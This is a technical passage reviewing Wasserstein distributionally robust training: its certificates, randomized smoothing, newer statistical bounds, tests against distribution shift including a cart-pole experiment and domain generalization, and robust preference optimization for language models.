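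### Whether the search finds the maximum

Computing a valid upper bound requires finding the true maximum for each surrogate. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, it underestimates the surrogate, and the result is not a certificate because it may be lower than the real worst-case loss.

When the penalized loss is strongly concave everywhere, the search for its maximum can stop early because the remaining error can be bounded. If the gradient at the stopping point has length $g$, the true maximum is at most $g^2 / (2(\gamma - L))$ above the value reached, so adding this amount gives a valid upper bound. In the worked example, one ascent step reaches 1.25, where the penalized loss is 0.6875 and the gradient is 0.5. The correction is $0.25/4 = 0.0625$, which brings the total to the exact surrogate of 0.75. Without concavity, this bound can fail because the penalized loss may have a higher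 peak elsewhere even when the gradient is small.

Sinha and colleagues suggest checking concavity approximately by computing second derivatives at each training point. Their main MNIST model passed this check on all but 2% of the training data. The certificate averages over every example, including those that failed, whose surrogates could be much higher than the search found. Curvature at one point also doesn't determine the curvature along the whole path an adversary might take.

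The 2020 version therefore adds a bound on $L$ that holds for all inputs. Let $\|\theta_j\|$ be the spectral norm of layer $j$'s weight matrix, the most that it can stretch any input. For a network of $l$ layers, each followed by an ELU,

$$L \le \sqrt{2}\,\beta_l + \alpha_l^2, \qquad \alpha_l = \prod_{j=1}^{l} \|\theta_j\|, \qquad \beta_l = \alpha_l \sum_{j=1}^{l} \alpha_j.$$

Here $\alpha_l$ limits how fast the network's output can change, and $\beta_l$ limits how fast its slope can change. If every spectral norm is 2, a two-layer network has $\alpha_2 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 4 \times (2 + 4) = 24$, so the bound is about 50. The bound grows to about 222 with three layers, 935 with four, and 4 million with ten. The calculation assumes that every layer stretches the signal as much as possible in the same direction, which real networks may never do.

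For the MNIST network trained at a penalty of 1, the bound was 1.23 million. With squared distance as the cost, a penalty of half that bound guarantees concavity. At that penalty, $\gamma\rho$ alone reaches $\log 2$ when the root-mean-square movement is about 0.001, and beyond that distance a certificate computed this way gives no information about error rates. For comparison, the average MNIST image has a Euclidean length of 9.2.

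Sinha and colleagues concede that a penalty above the bound may bring no appreciable robustness in practice. The results for their unregularized and most heavily regularized MNIST networks, described in the previous section, also suggest this. With moderate weight regularization, the bound fell to roughly 7,800, and the network trained with WRM at a penalty of 10,000 had a clean error of 4.8%. Attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.05 raised its error to 32.9%, compared with 31.8% for ERM under the same regularization. Error under these attacks was 18.3% with a penalty of 1 but 30.3% with a penalty of 10, so WRM had almost stopped helping at a penalty several hundred times lower than the bound.

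The Stanford Dogs classifier satisfied the condition, but a certificate for it would cover only changes to the extracted features, not to the photographs.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the search for a worst point. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, quote the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved the year before. If the top label has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other label has at most $p_B$, no change to the input shorter than

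$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the returned label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. The formula works for any classifier, including ReLU networks of any depth.

This certificate covers one prediction at a time, which the Wasserstein certificate cannot do. Yang and colleagues object that the certified label may be wrong, and that a radius for each input doesn't show how the classifier performs on the population. One can largely address this objection by counting the inputs in a labeled test set that are both correctly classified and certified.

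Individual radii can yield a distributional bound on errors. Le and colleagues describe a result by Ho-Nguyen and Wright in which the adversary can move the inputs by a limited total amount, and uses it on those that need the least movement to be misclassified. Suppose that 100 test images are all correctly classified with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Causing an error on any of them then requires a squared distance of at least 0.25. Under squared distance, a Wasserstein radius of 0.01 allows a total of 1 across the 100 images, enough for at most four errors.

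Yang and colleagues combined the two approaches by letting the adversary choose an input distribution, adding Gaussian noise to it, and bounding the average loss on the noisy result. Their comparison with the certificate of Sinha and colleagues favors smoothing partly because the noise counts toward the Wasserstein radius, which leaves the adversary fewer distributions to choose from. A lower worst-case loss in this comparison is therefore not evidence of a stronger defense.

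The paper's main bound also fails in some cases. The proof treats the noise as independent of the original input, but the optimal transport plan may make the two dependent. Suppose the inputs and the noise both follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution and the loss is always 1. If the adversary places every input at 0, adding the noise reproduces the original distribution, so the Wasserstein distance is zero. The average loss is 1, but at penalty 1 and radius 0.5 the stated bound is 0.5. The bound does hold if the adversary moves each input before independent noise is added and both movements count toward the allowed distance.

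A supporting lemma is more useful. If a loss lies between 0 and $M$, averaging it over the noise makes it smooth, with a smoothness constant of at most $2M/\sigma^2$, even for a ReLU network. The original theorems then apply to the averaged loss. For a loss capped at 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the constant is at most 8 regardless of depth, and any penalty above 4 makes the search objective concave under squared distance. The resulting certificate covers only the noisy classifier, and estimating the averages by sampling introduces another error.

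In their experiments, Yang and colleagues mostly used $\sigma = 0.1$ and a penalty of 1.5. At that $\sigma$, the lemma guarantees concavity for a loss capped at 1 only if the penalty is above 100, and the softmax loss they used has no cap. Their results are therefore empirical. On CIFAR-10, their method kept 66.9% accuracy under a 20-step projected-gradient attack, while the next best method in that comparison, TRADES, kept 50.4%. Their method also beat WRM at every penalty they tried. On MNIST, however, its certified accuracy was close to that of an earlier method that combined smoothing with adversarial training.

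### Bounds from 2026

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the worst-case loss without requiring the loss function to be smooth. For each distance $t$, it finds the largest rise in loss that moving any one training example by up to $t$ can cause. With squared distance, it plots this rise against $t^2$ and draws the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The curve's height at the squared radius limits how much the average loss can rise. The limit holds even if some examples move farther than others, because the average of a concave function's values is never higher than its value at the average.

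In the worked example, moving the point by $t$ raises the loss by at most $t + t^2/2$, which is already concave in $t^2$. A radius of 0.5 corresponds to $t = 1$ and a rise of 1.5. Adding the clean loss of 0.5 gives a bound of 2, which equals the exact worst case, whereas the certificate at penalty 3 gave 2.25. With many examples, this bound can be looser because it applies the loss growth of the most vulnerable example to all of them.

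Computing these rises exactly is usually intractable for a deep network, so Chu instead calculates concave upper bounds for each layer and combines them. These bounds improve most clearly on slope-based bounds when a function levels off. If the inputs to a layer of sigmoids move by up to 10 in the maximum norm, the outputs can move by at most 0.99, while a bound based only on the sigmoid's steepest slope, ¼, would allow 2.5.

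The sampling problem remains because Chu's bound applies to the population only by using a radius large enough to contain the true distribution. For $n$ examples with $m$ dimensions, this radius shrinks only as $n^{-1/m}$. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that factor is about 0.99, so the data barely reduce the radius.

In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) prove that a model that is nearly optimal for the worst case around the training sample is, with high probability, also nearly optimal for the worst case around the population. Theorem 3 of Sinha and colleagues bounds a given model's loss but does not compare it with the best achievable loss. Birrell and Shen's result also covers a wider range of transport costs, including ones that penalize the adversary only for moving an input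 beyond a set distance.

The certificate's error terms do not depend on the radius $r$. An earlier bound for Wasserstein distances of order $p$ contained the factor $r^{-(p-1)}$, so with $p = 2$, dividing the radius by ten multiplied that term by ten. This independence matters for adversarial training, where the radius is small but does not shrink as the sample grows.

Birrell and Shen assume that the loss is bounded and that the same limit on its slope with respect to the input holds for all models. Their bound also includes any optimization error, which is usually unknown for a deep network. Its complexity term still uses covering numbers over all inputs, the quantity that made the original population bound too large for deep networks.

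## What the method offers against distribution shift

The certificate covers every data distribution within its radius, so its usefulness against distribution shift depends on which real-world changes fall within that radius. Sinha and colleagues cite both shifting data and attacks as reasons to want robustness, but they limit their guarantees to small perturbations.

### Which shifts a small ball contains

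Suppose a new scanner makes every MNIST image brighter by 0.1 at each of its 784 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring pixels that were already white, each image moves a Euclidean distance of $0.1\sqrt{784} = 2.8$, about 30% of the average image's length of 9.21, but still shows the same digit. With squared distance as the transport cost, the brightened distribution is at a Wasserstein distance of $2.8^2 = 7.84$ from the original. No transport plan has a lower cost, because every plan has to move the average image by 2.8. This shift is almost 3,000 times as large as the one at which the MNIST certificate in the previous section stopped limiting error rates.

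The same radius would let the adversary turn seven black pixels white in every image, which could join two separate strokes. Euclidean distance measures how much the pixels change, whether or not the change affects the meaning.

A small ball does contain large changes that affect few images. At a radius of 0.01, the adversary can brighten about one image in 800 the way the scanner did. The ball therefore describes an occasional fault better than a permanent change of equipment.

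The paper's Wasserstein ball, however large, never contains a change in class proportions, because Sinha and colleagues give label changes infinite transport cost. If the training images are half cats and half dogs, but 60% of the images in use show cats, any transport plan must move at least a tenth of the probability mass from dogs to cats. Changing the mix of groups within a class has a finite transport cost, but a high one if the groups look different. An f-divergence ball contains both kinds of reweighting.

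Sinha and colleagues call their adversary a "covariate-shift adversary", but covariate shift usually means that the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Their adversary can change that probability. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with label A below zero and B above it. The adversary can move a point from 0.1 to −0.1 and keep its label B, although every input at −0.1 used to be an A. There are also covariate shifts that the adversary cannot produce. Making positive inputs more common, for example, also makes B more common, but the adversary cannot change labels, so no Wasserstein ball of any size contains that shift.

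The fixed-label adversary is a better model of processes that alter an input after its label is settled, such as fog or sensor drift.

### Bounds for a particular target

Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, analyzed this kind of process. Their learner has labeled examples from a source distribution $P$ and unlabeled inputs from a target distribution $Q$. They assume that an unknown transformation $T$ turned source inputs into target inputs and preserved the labels:

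$$P(Y \mid X = x) = Q(Y \mid X = T(x)).$$

If $T$ is also invertible and an optimal transport map for the inputs, the distance between the two labeled distributions equals the distance between their input distributions, so unlabeled data are enough to estimate it. Brightening meets these conditions, but a fault that reverses the sign of every input in the line example does not. The fault leaves the input distribution unchanged, so the estimated distance would be about zero even though a classifier trained on the source would always be wrong.

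The learner estimates the distance, adds a margin for sampling error, and trains against the worst distribution within the resulting radius $r$. Here $r$ is a Wasserstein distance of order $p$, so with $p = 2$ it is the square root of the radius used so far. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the trained model's loss on the target exceeds the best achievable by any model in its class by at most

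$$2Kr + \frac{48\,C}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{48\,K D^p}{\sqrt{n}\, r^{p-1}} + 3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$K$ limits how fast the loss changes with distance, $C$ measures the complexity of the model class, $D$ is the greatest distance between two examples, and $M$ is the highest possible loss. More labeled data shrinks every term except the first. For the brightened digits, $r$ is at least 2.8. If $K$ is 1, the first term alone is at least 5.6, more than twice the loss from giving all ten digits equal probability. The sampling margin also shrinks very slowly in high dimensions, as in Chu's bound.

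When $p$ is greater than 1, the third term contains the previous section's factor $r^{-(p-1)}$, which grows without limit as the radius approaches zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) criticizes an early bound by Lee and Raginsky for the same defect.

Lee and Raginsky also give an example in which robust training helps. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are two candidate models. The first has a loss of 1 on every input. The second has zero loss on inputs below 1 but a large loss, say 100, on inputs of 1 or more. ERM always picks the second. Moving every input above 0.9 to exactly 1 shifts the inputs by an average squared distance of only about 0.0003, but it raises the second model's average loss to 10. If the adversary can shift the inputs that far, the first model is the better choice. Choosing it helps if the inputs may drift upward, but otherwise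 it raises the loss from 0 to 1 with no benefit.

Lee and Raginsky describe Sinha and colleagues' method as a relaxed version of their own, with the penalty fixed in advance. They suggest trying penalties between 0 and $K/r^{p-1}$ to approximate training at a chosen radius $r$. With $p = 2$, the upper limit is $K/r$, so larger shifts require lower penalties, which make the inner search harder.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that show more directly when a larger radius could help. The bounds use Wasserstein distance with plain distance as the transport cost. For ERM, the bound on excess target loss contains $K$ times the distance from source to target. For DRO, it contains $K$ times the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball, plus a term that grows with the radius. If the target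 is 5 units away and the radius is 2, the distance multiplied by $K$ falls from 5 to 3. A radius of 5 reduces it to zero, but the increase in the radius term may outweigh this reduction.

Li and colleagues found that DRO has an advantage over a related method, robust satisficing, when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. They note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift. Their experiments cover stock ordering and distribution, so they give little evidence about neural networks.

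### A pole on a cart

Sinha and colleagues tested a shift directly in a control task. An agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and an episode ends after 400 steps or when the pole tips or the cart moves too far. They trained the agent with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward $Q(s, a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each update uses the reward and the estimated value of the next state. The robust version replaces the observed next state $\hat s$ with a worse one nearby:

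$$\arg\min_{s} \Big\{ r(s) + \lambda \max_a Q(s, a) + \gamma\, c(s, \hat s) \Big\},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ discounts the future. The agent used a table with 30 pole angles and 15 angular speeds. For this version, Sinha and colleagues dropped the middle term, so the adversary lowered only the immediate reward, $e^{-|\beta|}$ for a pole at angle $\beta$ from vertical. In effect, it tipped the pole slightly further at each step.

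They then changed the physics without retraining. They doubled or halved the pole's mass and length, and multiplied or divided gravity by five. The table gives mean episode lengths over 1,000 trials.

| Environment | Ordinary Q-learning | Robust Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

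Both agents reached 400 steps in all three easier environments. The standard errors were below 5 steps, so chance variation between trials cannot explain the gaps. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the perturbations encouraged exploration, as Sinha and colleagues suggest.

The cart-pole experiment is the paper's best evidence of robustness to a shift that no attacker designed, but it compares WRM only with ordinary training. Sinha and colleagues left out the fast gradient method because the size of WRM's perturbations changes with the agent's policy, so there was no clear budget to match. Training with random disturbances or varied physics would have been a useful comparison, and might have worked equally well. The adversary also suited the test, because both the adversary and unstable physics tip the pole.

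### Measuring distance in learned features

Pixel distance makes brightening expensive, and Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, responded by changing the transport cost. The team included Duchi. They measured distance between the outputs $g(x)$ of the network's last hidden layer:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|g(x) - g(x')\|^2 \quad \text{if } y = y', \text{ and } \infty \text{ otherwise.}$$

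They expected images with the same meaning to have similar features even when their pixels differ greatly. A moderate radius could then include changes in color or background.

Training alternates between ordinary updates and rounds of perturbation. In each round, the adversary perturbs copies of the training images by gradient ascent and adds them to the dataset. Later rounds can perturb these copies again, moving them further from the originals. WRM instead trains only on fresh perturbations of the original examples.

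For a high penalty, Volpi and colleagues' proof implies that the robust surrogate is close to

$$\ell + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big\| w_y - \sum_j p_j w_j \Big\|^2,$$

where $w_j$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $j$ and $p_j$ is the predicted probability of that class. The added term nearly vanishes when the network is confident of the correct label, so it acts mainly on uncertain or misclassified examples.

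The feature cost is partly circular, because the loss depends on an image only through its features. A change that leaves the features alone has zero cost, but it also leaves the loss unchanged. A change of lighting that confuses the network must have moved the features, so a small ball may again exclude it.

In the main experiment, Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit collections. They tried 11 penalties, each with one to four rounds of perturbation.

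| Test set | ERM accuracy | Range over the 44 settings |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.3% | 28.4–34.6% |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 54.8% | 53.9–60.1% |
| SYN (synthetic digits) | 40.6% | 40.5–45.0% |
| USPS (handwritten postal digits) | 78.9% | 75.8–78.8% |

Nearly every setting beat ERM on the first three collections, but the best model on SVHN still misclassified almost two-thirds of the images. Averaged over penalties, SVHN accuracy rose from 29.6% with one round to 33.1% with four. Varying the penalty from one millionth to 10,000 made little consistent difference. This is convenient because the penalty can't be tuned for an unknown target, but it suggests that the size of the ball explains little of the gain.

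On USPS, all 44 settings did worse than ERM. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to USPS's similarity to MNIST, since their adversary generates hard examples that are further away. A bound on the worst case covers nearby distributions, but lowering it doesn't necessarily improve results on each of them.

They also compared the two costs, using one round and a penalty of 10,000, and the feature cost gave better results on unseen domains than the pixel cost. ADDA, an adaptation method that trains on unlabeled images from the target, was clearly better than their method on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN.

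In a second experiment, networks labeled every pixel of computer-generated street scenes and were scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. After training on highway scenes at night, the method's network averaged 21.8% across ten combinations of new location and condition, compared with 13.1% for ERM. ERM did better after training on city scenes in spring, averaging 20.2% compared with 17.9% for the method.

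The NIPS reviews of *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018) were mixed. One reviewer called it a strong paper but asked whether feature distances are meaningful early in training. Another found the experiments too limited and asked whether the gains would persist in a well-regularized network. The rebuttal partly met this concern, but the reviewer still leaned toward rejection. The published paper reports that the method's gains added to those from ridge regularization, which penalizes large weights. A third reviewer pointed to the drop on USPS and the lack of results on the source domain. The published paper explains the drop but still gives no accuracy on MNIST, the source domain, so readers cannot tell whether the added robustness lowered accuracy there.

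### Tests on natural shifts

Larger studies soon gave reasons to doubt robust training in general. Taori and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models that were robust to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, were often little or no more robust to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main approach that helped. In the same year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their DomainBed benchmark to compare methods for generalizing to new domains on seven datasets. No method beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one percentage point on average. WILDS (2021), a collection of shifts from applications such as medical imaging and wildlife monitoring, also showed large drops in accuracy that existing methods did not remove.

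The DRO method in both DomainBed and WILDS was group DRO, which minimizes the worst loss over known groups in the training data, so the results are only indirect evidence about DRO over Wasserstein balls. They do show that a model trained with a worst-case objective still needs to be tested on the shift that matters.

Duchi and Namkoong also worked on other kinds of shift. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), they used f-divergences to protect subpopulations that nobody has identified in advance. Training puts more weight on examples with high losses, which can include those from a minority group whose high loss the average hides. With Liu, Wang and Cui, Namkoong examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets (2023) and found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common. The fixed-label adversary can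 imitate some of these changes by moving inputs across a class boundary. But if borrowers with the same records start to default more often, the class proportions change and the shift lies outside every ball.

Duchi also co-wrote *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) with Raghunathan and others. They constructed a convex problem in which one model is best on both clean and perturbed data given unlimited examples, but adversarial training on a finite sample lowers clean accuracy. Because the problem is convex, poor optimization cannot be the cause.

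More recent results depend on the task and the perturbations. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for recordings of birds. Robey (2025), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, replaced pixel distance with learned models of natural variation, such as changes in brightness or snowfall. The adversary can then brighten a whole image without being penalized for every pixel it changes, but someone has to know which variation to model. In the same thesis, Robey describes a method that aims for good performance on most domains instead of the worst one, and reports that it outperformed leading methods on several benchmarks. This method avoids the tendency to overcompensate for rare events, which *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes as a weakness of worst-case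 techniques.

### Preference training for language models

Researchers have since used Wasserstein DRO to train language models on human preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled by which one people preferred. People in other places or at other times may prefer different responses. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) therefore minimized the worst DPO loss over a set of distributions around the training data. They developed two versions, one with a Wasserstein ball and one with a Kullback-Leibler ball.

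Each example in their formulation consists of a prompt, two responses and a preference label. The Wasserstein adversary can reverse the label at a finite transport cost, whereas Sinha and colleagues rule this out by giving label changes an infinite cost. This matters because when people's preferences change, the same prompts and responses get different labels.

Xu and colleagues proved that the error in the robust parameters shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for log-linear models, a much simpler class than full language models. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$. For large language models, they used approximations because they judged standard alternating-gradient methods, which include WRM, to be unstable and impractical.

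Their experiments included Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used one reward model to generate the training preferences and evaluated the results on different reward objectives. Both robust versions of DPO consistently did better than ordinary DPO when the objectives changed. This supports the general approach, but the shifts came from automated scores rather than new groups of people.

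*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, compares this work to robust control. Here the adversary shifts the preference data, while in robust control it shifts the transitions between states, as in the cart-pole test. *TPO* (2026) further divides the problem into three kinds of change: in the mix of user groups, in the prompts within a group, and in the preferences themselves. According to the paper, existing robust DPO methods do not address all three jointly. It proposes a set of distributions with a separate level for each.
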